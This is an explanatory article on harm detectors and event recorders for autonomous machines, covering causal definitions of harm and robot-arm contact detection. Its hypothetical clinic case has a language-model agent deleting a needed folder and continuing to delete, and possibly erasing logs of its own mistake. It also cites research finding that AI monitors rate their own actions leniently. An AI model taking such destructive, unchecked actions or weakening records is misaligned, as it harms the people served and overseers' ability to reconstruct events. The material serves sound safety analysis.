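# Machines that detect the harm they cause, and records that show what they did

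## The two proposals and the terms they need

An autonomous machine chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Robots, automated vehicles and software agents built on language models all do this to some degree, and all sometimes cause harm. Researchers have proposed two tools to deal with this. A *harm detector* is a component that detects whether harm is occurring or has occurred. If it finds harm, it triggers a *halt*, which stops some or all of the machine's actions until someone with authority permits them again. An *event recorder* is a device or program that stores what the machine sensed, decided and did, so that investigators can work out what happened and why.

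Recorders are the older idea. Larger aircraft began to carry flight data recorders in 1958 (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*), and engineers later fitted similar loggers to industrial plant and road vehicles. *The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed an equivalent for robots and other autonomous systems. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, describes a proposal to extend black boxes even to robotic lawnmowers. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) and *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) present designs that apply the idea to language-model agents.

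On the detector side, Arkin and Ulam (2009), in *An ethical adaptor*, built a prototype in which a variable named "guilt" alters a military robot's behaviour while it operates. This "guilt" is a number in a program and implies no feeling. *Mechanical Conscience* by Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026) uses a related quantity, "mechanical guilt", which accumulates as a system's behaviour departs from its norms. The paper presents a mathematical framework with illustrative results, and nobody has yet shown it running in a deployed machine.

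### Agents, tool calls and telemetry

A language model takes in text and produces more text, so on its own it cannot delete a file or send a payment. A *language-model agent* is a language model that acts through software tools, such as commands, files and web requests. To use a tool, the model writes a *tool call*, which is a request in a set format that names the tool and the values to pass to it. The surrounding program reads the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input.

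The loop then repeats, and an agent on a long job may go through it thousands of times over hours or days, according to Bindschaedler and colleagues. They say such agents typically fail by taking a wrong sequence of actions rather than by giving a wrong answer. Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes a single run as a cascade in which instructions lead to model calls, model calls to tool calls, and tool calls to changes in files and on networks, sometimes through other agents that the first one starts.

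*Telemetry* is data on a system's behaviour that is sent to an outside party while the system runs. A car that reports its braking to the manufacturer sends telemetry, and so does an agent whose tool calls appear on a dashboard at the company that runs it. Telemetry and an event recorder may carry the same data, but telemetry leaves the machine at once and somebody may act on it during the run, whereas a recorder can sit unread until something goes wrong. Proposals for recorders often include an outside copy as well, because it survives if an intruder takes over the machine.

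### The clinic's bookings

In a hypothetical case, a small clinic keeps its appointments on a server, and an IT company maintains that server with the help of a language-model agent. The company is the agent's *operator*, which means it runs the agent. A different firm built the agent and is its *developer*.

At 10:00 the server is nearly full, and a technician at the IT company tells the agent to free disk space without naming a folder. The agent lists the folders by size, selects a large one with an uninformative name and deletes it with a tool call. The tool returns a success message, and the agent moves on to the next folder. The clinic's booking program reads its data from the deleted folder, but it loaded a copy into memory earlier in the morning, so at first nothing seems wrong. At 10:30 the program tries to reload the data and finds none, while the agent continues to clear folders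 on the same server. The receptionist cannot open the bookings, patients are waiting, and nobody in the building knows whether a backup exists.

No single step in this story looks like a malfunction. The instruction was legitimate, the command ran correctly, and the disk has more free space than before.

### Detecting harm and halting

For the agent to halt because of the bookings, two judgements must be correct. The first is that the failure at the front desk is a harm, and the second is that the agent's deletion half an hour earlier caused it. The second is an example of *self-attribution*, a system's judgement that its own action caused an event. Both judgements are hard here because the deletion tool reported success and the failure appeared in another program on somebody else's screen. Unless an error message or a complaint reaches the agent, it has no evidence of the failure.

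A harm detector is *internal* if it runs inside the system that acts, and *external* if it does not. In the clinic case, an external detector could be a small program that checks every minute whether the booking service still responds. In *The "big red button" is too late*, Arnold and Scheutz argue that emergency stop buttons for AI systems are unreliable because outside intervention arrives too late, and they propose a continuing check built into the system.

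A halt need not stop everything a machine does. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, describes a robot that loses permission to fire when its guilt value passes a threshold. It cannot fire until people have reviewed the mission, but it may continue reconnaissance. Similarly, the clinic's agent could lose its delete tool but keep its read-only tools, which it might use to find a backup. After a fault or a crash, an automated vehicle seeks a stable stopped state called the *minimal risk condition*. Despite its name, this is not necessarily the least risky state available.

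Detectors of this kind differ from filters, which check an action before the machine takes it. The "artificial conscience" in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) is a filter that analyses potential actions and removes the harmful ones. At the clinic, a filter would have had to work out at 10:00, from a folder's size and name, that a booking program depended on it. A detector would have had evidence that was easier to interpret at 10:30, but only after the first damage had occurred. A machine can use both, with the detector looking for harm from actions the filter let through.

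### Recording for use afterwards

An event recorder attached to the clinic's agent would store the technician's instruction, the deletion command with the folder's full path, the time and the success message. The design by Bindschaedler and colleagues includes such entries, along with any automatic check the command passed and the identity of anyone who approved it. In one of their scenarios, which resembles the clinic's case, a coding agent deletes a live database, and reviewers have to find out which tool call ran, which safeguard evaluated it and whether a human approved it.

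Such a record would probably not contain the harm. The agent's log contains the instruction, the success message and then the move to the next folder. The error at 10:30 is in the booking program's log, if that program keeps one, and somebody has to compare the two logs to see the connection. The team behind the ethical black box acknowledges in an article for the World Economic Forum (2022) that people still have to interpret the data the box records.

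Investigators also need some assurance that nobody has changed the record. A record is *tamper-resistant* if its design makes it difficult to alter, and *tamper-evident* if its design lets people detect alterations. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that a cybersecurity centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has called for logging that resists tampering by agent systems. An agent could destroy records without malice. Old log files are among the first things a person deletes from a full disk, and an agent that did the same could erase the evidence of its own mistake while following the technician's instruction exactly.

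### Each without the other, and both together

A recorder does not need a harm detector. Winfield and colleagues require data to flow only from the robot to the black box, so that the box cannot affect what the robot does. The software in *NovaFabric* is also passive by default. If the recorder hits an error, the agent keeps running, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili says the software is not meant for real-time monitoring or alerting. A recorder like this would give the IT company an exact account of the deletion but would not stop it, so the agent would still be deleting folders at 10:31.

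A detector can also work without a recorder. A household fuse cuts the current when too much flows, without recording which appliance was at fault. A monitor that switched off the agent's tools as soon as the booking service failed would save the remaining folders, but the next day the technician might not be able to tell which of the morning's deletions did the damage.

Combining the two proposals adds a new kind of entry to the record, the machine's own time-stamped output "I caused this". Existing designs come close to including this entry but don't. The draft standard by Winfield and colleagues has an optional field for a robot's decision and the reason for it, which could hold such an entry. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) proposes that the black box store the internal states of the robot's "ethical governor", a component that checks actions before the robot takes them, so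 that an investigator can see why it allowed a bad action. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately exclude the model's reasoning, partly because reasoning traces vary between providers and versions. They log the observable outcome of an action without the agent's interpretation of it.

The extra entry is most useful for its timing. Suppose the record shows a self-attribution at 10:31 and another deletion at 10:32. An investigator can then tell that the detector worked and the halt failed, which a list of commands alone would not show. The investigator should be more cautious about using the entry as evidence of the cause. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) compares AI models' risk ratings of an action when it is hypothetical and when it counts as their own, and concludes in its subtitle that AI monitors "go easy on themselves". An agent could also make the opposite error. If a network fault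 had brought down the bookings at 10:30, an agent that had just deleted a large folder might wrongly attribute the failure to itself.

The two designs also conflict. To connect the failure at 10:30 with the deletion at 10:00, the detector needs some memory of what the agent did, and the event recorder is the obvious source. But a recorder that the machine consults is no longer passive. Winfield and colleagues face a version of this problem in their own proposal. They would like a robot to answer the question "Why did you just do that?" from its black box, and they admit in a footnote that this would break the rule of one-way flow. Giving the detector a separate, read-only copy would keep the original untouched, but the machine's behaviour would still depend on what the recorder had stored.

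### Four questions

Discussions of harmful machines often treat as one question what are really four:

1. Did harm occur?
2. Did this system cause it?
3. What should the system do now?
4. Who must answer for it?

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. If the booking program had found a second copy of its data at 10:30, the deletion would have caused a brief switch between copies and arguably no harm. In the case of the network fault, there is harm, but the agent did not cause it. Neither the presence of harm nor its cause is simple to determine, even when all the facts are known. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) tells a short story about a man named Bob and remarks that the story is fairly straightforward to model causally, but that it is far less clear whether anything harmed Bob and, if so, who or what did.

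The question about this system concerns the *actual cause*, which is what caused a particular event rather than what tends to cause events of that kind. An event usually has several actual causes. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) counts something as causally responsible if it was *a* cause, whether or not it was the only or the most important one. By that standard, the deletion and the technician's vague instruction both helped cause the clinic's trouble. Some theorists prefer a graded measure called the *degree of responsibility*. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is lower when more changes to the situation are needed before the outcome depends on the act.

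What the system should do now is a practical question, and the answer can differ from what its role in causing the harm would suggest. An agent may have good reason to stop deleting things even if it is unclear whether it broke the bookings. If it certainly did break them, it may still be the quickest means of restoring them. In practice, many harmful systems keep running. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of recorded AI incidents, found a stop in 18% of incidents with non-agentic tools, 23% of those with systems that assist a human decision and 32% of those with agentic systems, which act over several steps under limited supervision. These figures cover all stops, not only those in which a machine halted itself.

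The question of who must answer for harm concerns people and institutions. Porter and colleagues separate causal responsibility from three other senses: the tasks and duties that come with a role, liability to legal sanction, and moral responsibility. In their framework, an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but it cannot bear legal or moral duties. They note that no legal system treats it as a person, and they hold that it cannot choose to act differently. The output "I caused this" is therefore relevant to causal responsibility but does not settle who must answer. At the clinic, the candidates include the technician who typed the instruction, the operator that let the agent delete files on a medical practice's server, and the developer that shipped the agent without a confirmation step. The clinic may also have to explain why nobody there knew about a backup.

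## What it means for a machine to cause harm

The agent deleted a folder at 10:00, and the clinic's bookings failed at 10:30. The obvious reason to call this harm is that the patients would have kept their appointments if the agent had left the folder alone. Under what philosophers call the *counterfactual comparative account*, an act harms someone if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes this as the most widely accepted definition of harm. Lawyers use a similar "but-for" test, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened but for the first.

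The test suits a machine because it only requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the act. But small changes to the clinic's story make the test give the wrong answer.

### Three cases that defeat the simple test

Suppose the IT company runs two agents on the server, both instructed to free disk space. The first deletes the booking folder at 10:00. The second sends a command to delete the same folder at 10:01 and finds nothing there. If the first agent had done nothing, the second would have deleted the folder, and the bookings would still have failed at 10:30. The patients would have been no better off, so by the simple test the first agent did not harm them. The second agent did not harm them either, because its command had no effect. This is *preemption*, in which one cause acts first and prevents another from producing the same result.

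In *overdetermination*, two causes both operate, and each is enough to produce the harm alone. Suppose the booking program checks for both a data folder and a settings folder before it reloads. The first agent deletes one and the second agent deletes the other. If either agent had left its folder in place, the other deletion would still have made the bookings fail, so the simple test again clears both agents.

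The third case is an *omission*. At 10:00 the agent sees error messages showing that the disk is failing, and it reports nothing. Nobody deletes anything, but the disk stops working at 10:30. By the simple test the agent harmed the patients, because a warning would have given the technician time to copy the data. That may be right, but the same test implies that the patients were also harmed by anyone who could have bought the clinic a second disk and didn't. The test doesn't distinguish harming people from failing to benefit them. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* gives the example of Batman, who thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but few people would say that Batman harmed him.

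### Actual cause

Preemption and overdetermination are problems for any but-for test of causation, whether or not anyone comes to harm. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock arrives first. The bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, so her throw fails the test even though it plainly shattered the bottle.

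Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's solution starts from a *causal model*, which is a list of variables with an equation for each one that gives its value in terms of the others. Background factors outside the model, together called the *context*, set the starting values. An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value, ignoring its usual equation, and the remaining equations then give the consequences.

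The preemption case needs five variables, each of which is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- A: the first agent sends its delete command.
- B: the second agent sends its delete command.
- RA: the first agent's command removes the folder.
- RB: the second agent's command removes the folder.
- F: the bookings fail.

RA equals A. RB is 1 if B is 1 and RA is 0, because the second command only works if the folder is still there. F is 1 if either RA or RB is 1. In the actual events, A, B, RA and F are 1 and RB is 0.

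Setting A to 0 makes RB equal 1, so F stays at 1 and the but-for test fails. Halpern and Pearl repeat the test while holding some other facts as they actually were. The second agent's command did not remove the folder, so the analyst can hold RB at 0. Setting A to 0 then makes F equal 0, so the first agent's command was an actual cause. The second agent's command fails this test. Whatever the analyst holds fixed, setting B to 0 leaves F at 1, because the first agent removed the folder.

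Formally, let M be the model, u the context and φ the outcome. X may be one variable or several. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ in (M, u) if three conditions hold:

- **AC1.** X = x and φ are both true in (M, u).
- **AC2.** There is a set of variables W, whose actual values are w, and an alternative value x′ of X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
- **AC3.** X is minimal, so no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

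The line in AC2 means that if one sets X to x′ and holds W at its actual values, φ does not happen. When W is empty, this is the ordinary but-for test. AC3 excludes causes with irrelevant parts. Halpern points out that without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

This 2015 definition is the third version. The 2001 and 2005 versions also let the analyst give W values that it did not actually have, subject to further restrictions. The change affects cases of overdetermination, such as the two agents that deleted a necessary folder. Under the older versions, each agent caused the failure, because its deletion would have been decisive if the other agent had done nothing. The 2015 version rules out that comparison because the other agent did act. It counts only the two deletions together as a cause, and each deletion as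 "part of a cause".

Halpern describes a similar case in which company A dumps 100 kg of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60 kg, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kg to kill the fish, both companies are causes under every version. If 50 kg is enough, each company is a cause under the older versions, but only the two together are a cause under the 2015 version. If it takes 80 kg, company A is the only cause under the 2015 version, even though company B would typically be considered a contributor in law. Halpern says the right answer here is unclear, and that he knows of no convincing way to prove any definition of causation right.

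So the designer of a self-attribution component has to choose a definition before the output "I caused this" has a precise meaning. In the two-folder case, that output is true of each agent under the older versions and false under the newest, although "I was part of the cause" would be true.

The result also depends on which variables the model contains. If the preemption model had only A, B and F, it would be identical to a model of overdetermination and would not distinguish the agent that removed the folder from the one that acted too late. A log that lists commands without their effects supports only this cruder model. Some delete commands report success even if the folder is already gone, so their success messages would not show which agent removed it.

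The same framework can represent omissions, because "the agent reports the fault" can be a variable with the value 0. But it can represent everyone else's failure to report the fault in the same way. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded that structural equations alone are not enough and combined them with a theory of defaults, which concerns what normally happens. In later work of this kind, the analyst ignores comparisons with situations that are less normal than the actual one. A maintenance agent normally reports a failing disk, but a receptionist does not normally inspect a server, so only the agent's silence would count as a cause. *AUDITA* (2026), which describes software that computes responsibility from logs, defines omissions in terms of duties.

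### Degree of responsibility

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define an act's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of changes to the actual situation that would make the outcome depend on the act. An act that is not a cause has a degree of 0. Their definition uses the 2001 version of actual cause, which allows such changes.

The main example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each vote for the winner is decisive, so k is 0 and each of those voters has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so k is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6.

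At the clinic, an agent that deletes the only necessary folder has a degree of responsibility of 1. If two agents each delete a necessary folder, the harm depends on one agent's deletion only after one change, undoing the other deletion, so each agent's degree is 1/2. With three agents and three necessary folders, two changes are needed and each agent's degree is 1/3.

In the preemption case, the first agent's score can be 1 or 1/2. If the analyst freezes RB at its actual value of 0, nothing has been changed, so the score is 1. But this means imagining that the folder was still there at 10:01, that the second agent sent a working delete command, and that the folder survived. Chockler and Halpern allow the analyst to exclude unreasonable combinations like this one. The analyst must then imagine that the second agent sent no command, which is one change, so the score falls to 1/2.

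Some evidence suggests that the scale matches how people judge responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research, reports an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a game of counting triangles. Chockler and Halpern's model predicted participants' judgements more accurately than either a simple counterfactual model or a model based on how far each player's count was from the true number.

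Even so, the score would be a poor trigger for a halt, because it falls as more agents join in, although the damage stays the same. If agents halted only at scores above 0.4, two agents that each deleted a necessary folder would both stop, but three agents that did the same would all continue.

The degree of responsibility also doesn't account for what the agent knew, so Chockler and Halpern define a *degree of blame*, the expected degree of responsibility given the agent's beliefs before it acted. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one rifle has live bullets, and none of the marksmen knows which. The man with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If the clinic's agent had put the chance that a program needed the folder at 5%, its degree of blame would be about 0.05. A court might instead consider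 what the agent should have known. If a simple check would have shown that the booking program used the folder, the agent's degree of blame by that standard would be close to 1. Chockler and Halpern say that neither measure is enough to determine moral responsibility, because both leave out the agent's intentions and the alternatives it had.

### From cause to harm

An act can cause an outcome that harms nobody, so a definition of harm also needs some measure of how well people are doing. *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, adds two items to the causal model. The first is a *utility*, written u, which is a number from 0 to 1 for how good each outcome is for the person concerned. The second is a *default utility*, written d, which is the level of welfare that serves as the baseline for that person. An act X = x that led to outcome o harmed the person if:

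- **H1.** u(o) < d, so she ended up below the default.
- **H2.** There is an alternative act x′ and an outcome o′ with u(o′) > u(o), such that doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′.

"Caused" in H2 has the Halpern–Pearl meaning, so preemption is no longer a problem. The default resolves the golf club example, because Robin had no reason to expect the clubs. He is therefore not below his default, and H1 fails. If Batman were a professional golfer who bought clubs every season for Robin, his caddy, the default would be higher and H1 would hold. The definition also needs the contrast with a better outcome, because some diseases allow only temporary relief. Even a successful operation then leaves the patient below the default of good health, but the surgeon did not harm her, because no alternative would have left her better off.

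The choice of default often determines whether a machine counts as having caused harm. In one of the paper's examples, a system that reads brain scans more accurately than people do overall misses an operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family says a human would probably have found the tumour. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with outcomes possible under that policy. Applying the definition shows that they disagree about the default, but it does not settle who is right.

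A third condition separates harm from *strict harm*:

- **H3.** The outcome that would really have followed from x′, with nothing frozen, is no worse than o.

In the paper's main example, an autonomous car detects a stationary car ahead on a highway. An alert would give the autonomous car's driver, Bob, 10 seconds to react, but the cars would collide in 8. The autonomous car steers into the safety fence and Bob is injured, but he would have been hurt much more seriously if his car had done nothing. Suppose that no injury has a utility of 1, the fence injury 0.5, and the collision 0, and that the default utility is 1.

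Bob's outcome is below the default, so H1 holds. For H2, the analyst holds fixed the fact that the car did not hit the stationary car and removes the turn into the fence. Bob is then unhurt, so the turn caused an outcome of 0.5 rather than 1, and the car harmed Bob. But H3 fails, because without the turn the outcome would actually have been 0. The manufacturer can say that the car harmed Bob but was justified in doing so. Bob claims that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved safely around the obstacle. This adds a third option to the model, with an outcome of 1, and if Bob is right about his driving, the harm was strict.

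In another case from the paper, a military drone decides to bomb a rebel camp to stop the rebels from killing everyone in a refugee camp nearby, but it hits the refugee camp by mistake. The refugees would all have died anyway, so by the simple test the drone did not harm them. Under the new definition, the analyst holds fixed the fact that the rebels killed nobody. Without the bomb the refugees would then have lived, so the drone harmed them if the default is survival. H3 also holds, because death at the hands of the rebels would have been no worse for them than death from the bomb. The drone therefore did strict harm, whereas the car did so only if Bob is right.

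In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) extend the definition to measure how much harm was done. For each alternative, they subtract the utility of the actual outcome from either the default or the utility of the alternative outcome, whichever is lower. The harm is the largest such difference, or 0 if none is positive. Bob's harm is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

### Harm measured against a default action

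Richens and colleagues use a default *action* instead of a default level of welfare. If the agent took action a in context x and the outcome was y, the harm compared with the default action ā is:

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

The sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action might have produced. P is the probability of that outcome given what actually happened, and U is the person's utility. The "max" means only outcomes in which the person would have been better off add to the harm. A matching formula gives the benefit, and the expected benefit minus the expected harm equals the gain in expected utility over the default action.

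Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom die of the disease. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% survival rate, so an algorithm based only on outcomes cannot distinguish them, but the researchers say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1. Their measure of harm explains this preference. If the default action is no treatment, treatment 1 harms no one, while treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, the half of those it kills who would have survived untreated.

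Beckers and colleagues calculate different figures for the same example:

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
| Patients harmed, according to Richens and colleagues | 0% | 10% |
| Patients harmed, according to Beckers and colleagues | 16% | 20% |

They count everyone treatment 2 kills as harmed, because the treatment kills them before the disease can. They also compare the treatments with each other. Treatment 2 would have saved four-fifths of the 20% who die after treatment 1, so they count 16% of patients as harmed by treatment 1. They object that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Their own 16% figure is awkward too, because it includes patients on whom treatment 1 had no effect.

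The objection about inaction applies to the agent that ignored the failing disk. If its default action is to do nothing, its silence can never count as harm. Richens and colleagues allow other defaults, such as standard clinical practice, and the IT company could similarly use a maintenance checklist that includes reporting disk errors. But *A Causal Analysis of Harm* points out a different problem with such defaults. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction, the doctor's action is the default action, so the calculated harm is zero.

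The measure is useful for machines that plan ahead because a program can subtract the expected harm, multiplied by a chosen weight, from the expected utility of each option. Richens and colleagues call this weight *harm aversion*. At a weight of zero, the program accepts any extra harm that brings an equal extra benefit. At a higher weight, it requires more benefit for the same harm.

### The philosophers' dispute

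Philosophers had argued about the counterfactual account for years before computer scientists formalised it. Ben Bradley considered preemption and the account's failure to distinguish harm from a lack of benefit very serious problems. He concluded that the concept of harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with better-behaved notions. Hanna (2016), in *Harm*, defended the account against both objections. In reply, de Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, argued that Hanna's defence fails and that both problems arise because people judge harm using unstated ideas about well-being that the account leaves out. The default utility in Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's definition makes some of those ideas explicit, but somebody still has to supply them.

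In *The question-centered account of harm and benefit*, Thieme offers another explanation of why the earlier account goes wrong. He argues that it evaluates every act by the same criterion, when only some alternatives are relevant in a given situation. This resembles the dispute over whether alerting Bob was one of the car's options.

Other objections concern several acts at once. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg argued that, under the counterfactual account, an act that harms someone could leave her better off than another act that would benefit her. *How Harms Can Be Better than Benefits* (2022) answers them with the idea of plural harm, in which several events together harm a person. This resembles Halpern's treatment of overdetermination, where two deletions together are the cause. Daniel Immerman proposed a rival, the "worse than nothing" account. Johansson and Risberg argue in *The Worse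 than Nothing Account of Harm* that it fails when an agent performs several actions simultaneously. Software agents can easily do this, for example by deleting one folder while copying another.

Justin Klocksiem, another defender of the counterfactual account, tried to solve the problem of failing to benefit by distinguishing between a harm existing and an agent having done harm. On this view, Robin's lack of golf clubs might be a harm even though Batman did no harm. In *Doing Harm*, Carlson, Johansson and Risberg raise three sets of problems for this approach. Alastair Norcross goes further than these critics and holds that no act really harms anyone independently of context, a view that *Some Acts Really Harm* disputes.

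Engineers can build a harm detector before this debate ends, but they have to take a position in it when they choose a test for harm. A detector that uses the simple test will miss harm the machine caused whenever a second agent was about to do the same thing.

### What a detector would need

A detector needs a causal model of a machine's surroundings to apply any of these definitions while the machine runs. Engineers can build one for a system whose parts they know. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026), for example, uses a causal model to explain failures of an autonomous-car system. But the clinic's agent works on a server its developer has never seen, so the agent would have to discover that the booking program reads from the folder. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines a version of harm relative to an AI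 system's own internal model. If the agent's model doesn't link the folder to the bookings, the calculated harm of the deletion is zero, no matter how many patients are waiting.

Past data cannot fully replace the model. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) notes that observational data cannot identify counterfactual harm without further assumptions. Even with data on thousands of deletions and failures, a detector might still be unable to determine whether these bookings would have failed anyway.

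The calculation may also be slow. Deciding whether something is an actual cause is "DP-complete", so in practice the time needed is likely to grow exponentially with the number of variables. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement* (2024) warns that standard solvers may not be able to handle very large models or logs, and reports that searching a simplified model first is faster by several orders of magnitude. Beckers and colleagues are less worried, because they expect most models to be small and the but-for test, which needs much less computation, to be enough in many cases. That is plausible for a car with two or three options, but less so for an agent that has made thousands of tool calls, unless something first picks out the few that matter.

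The detector also needs a default utility, which the causal model does not contain. Beckers and colleagues show that changing the default can change which choice is less harmful, even when the medical facts stay the same. Suppose a drug keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery cures her completely but kills her with a small probability p. If the default is full health, the drug causes a harm of 0.5 and the surgery has an expected harm of only p. If she has lived with the drug for years and 0.5 is now her default, the drug causes no harm and the surgery has an expected harm of 0.5p. For the clinic's agent, a default could come from the maintenance contract, for instance a rule that the booking service must always respond.

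Finally, someone has to list the people whose welfare counts. The definitions above measure harm to one person at a time, and adding up the results raises questions of fairness. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000. Most people would judge the policies differently if one harmed people at random and the other harmed a single identifiable group. Beckers and colleagues suggest a penalty for harm that falls disproportionately on such a group, but the modeller must name the groups in advance. At the clinic, the agent's instructions came from a technician who wanted more disk space, and they didn't mention patients. If the agent's list had included only the technician, it would have detected no harm at 10:30, because he had the free space he had asked for.

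## How robots detect harm they have caused

Many robot arms that work beside people already detect physical contact, which often involves harm. The software needs only an accurate model of the arm, not a definition of harm or a list of the people who matter. It stops the arm when the arm's motion differs from what the model predicts. Arkin and Ulam's ethical adaptor, the military prototype with the variable named "guilt", has the harder task of estimating how much damage a robot's own shot did to people and buildings.

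### Contact detection in robot arms

Cameras can help a robot arm avoid collisions, but people often move too fast for this to be reliable. *Robot Collisions* (Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer, 2017) puts human motion at about ten times the speed of a typical highly geared robot, so it is practically impossible to guarantee in advance that the two won't collide. The arm therefore also needs to detect contact. The methods in the survey use only sensors inside the arm, which measure its joint positions and the torque (turning force) its motors apply.

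From the motor torques and a model of the arm's weight and inertia, the software can calculate how the arm should move. If the arm moves differently, something outside it must be pushing on it. The most direct way to calculate the outside force requires the arm's acceleration. Most arms measure only position, though, and calculating acceleration from position greatly amplifies sensor noise. Haddadin and colleagues recommend tracking momentum instead, because it requires only velocity. An arm's *generalized momentum* is

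p = M(q) q̇

where q is the list of joint angles, q̇ is the list of joint velocities, and M(q) is the arm's inertia, which changes with its pose. If friction is negligible, the momentum changes at the rate

ṗ = τ_m − β + τ_ext

Here τ_m is the motor torque, β covers gravity and the effects of the arm's own motion, and τ_ext is the torque from outside, which is the only unknown. The software predicts what the momentum should be, subtracts the prediction from the measured momentum, and multiplies the difference by a gain K. The result is called the *residual*:

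r(t) = K [p(t) − p(0) − ∫₀ᵗ (τ_m − β + r) ds]

The integral is the momentum the arm should have gained since time 0. It includes r because r is the software's current estimate of the outside torque. If the model of the arm is perfect, the formula simplifies to

ṙ = K (τ_ext − r)

The residual stays at zero while nothing touches the arm. During contact it rises towards the true outside torque, and afterwards it falls back to zero. A higher gain makes the residual respond faster.

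A simpler method monitors the arm's energy, but it misses some contacts. When Haddadin and colleagues pushed on an arm at rest, the energy signal did not respond, because a force that moves nothing transfers no energy. The signal also missed a vertical force on an arm moving horizontally. The momentum method can detect contact with an arm at rest, but it misses forces that exert no torque on any joint, such as a push straight along a fully stretched arm towards its base.

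The residual also helps locate the contact. A push on one segment of the arm can turn only the joints between that segment and the base, so the last joint with a residual shows which segment was pushed. In one test, a person blocked a moving arm by hitting its fourth segment with his hand. The residuals at the second and fourth joints passed their thresholds, and the software correctly identified the fourth segment.

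### False alarms and missed contacts

In a real arm the residual is never exactly zero, because sensors are noisy, friction varies with load and temperature, and the model contains errors. Haddadin and colleagues run the arm through a range of motions with nothing touching it, then set each joint's threshold to the largest residual measured there plus a safety margin. The software reports a contact only when a residual exceeds its threshold. This prevents most false alarms, but the arm can miss light contacts and detect softer ones late.

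The equation above shows how this happens. If the outside torque has a constant value T, the residual after time t is T(1 − e^(−Kt)). In the hand test, the threshold at the fourth joint was 4 newton-metres (N·m), which was 5% of the joint's maximum torque. The gain on the real arm could be between 25 and 75 per second. With a perfect model, the residual would take the following times to reach the threshold:

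| Outside torque at the joint | Gain of 25 per second | Gain of 75 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 N·m | 9 ms | 3 ms |
| 5 N·m | 64 ms | 21 ms |
| 3 N·m | never | never |

A higher gain shortens the delay but lets more noise through, so engineers must raise the threshold or accept false alarms. In a simulation of a robot hitting a person's head, almost immediate detection required a gain of at least 500 per second, far above the practical maximum.

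*Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) extends the same method to legged robots, and *SafePR* (2025) extends it to parallel robots, in which several linked chains move one platform. *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors* (2025) describes the same trade-off. Noise can cause false alarms that make the robot less efficient, while a low gain delays the signal and can eventually cause missed contacts. The paper proposes combining the joint measurements with data from inertial sensors.

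Even a fast detector responds only after contact has begun. Haddadin and colleagues drove a robot arm into the head of a crash-test dummy at 2 metres per second. The contact lasted about 10 milliseconds, and the software detected it after about 5. In the hand test, the arm took about 200 milliseconds to come to rest. Stopping this slowly can do little about the first impact, but it can keep the arm from continuing to push.

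Stopping is also not always the safest reaction. Haddadin and colleagues warn that a stopped arm may block or constrain the person, and they list alternatives such as moving back or letting the joints yield. The choice depends on the type of contact, such as whether it was accidental or intentional, which the residual alone does not show. Self-driving cars also have to choose a reaction after contact. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi detected a collision and then tried to pull over while a pedestrian was trapped underneath it.

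### Contact and injury

A residual measures torque, and a harmless contact can produce the same torque as one that seriously injures someone. Safety standards deal with injury separately, by limiting how hard a robot may press on a person. The latest revision of ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, incorporates a formerly separate document on robots that share a workspace with people, according to The Robot Report.

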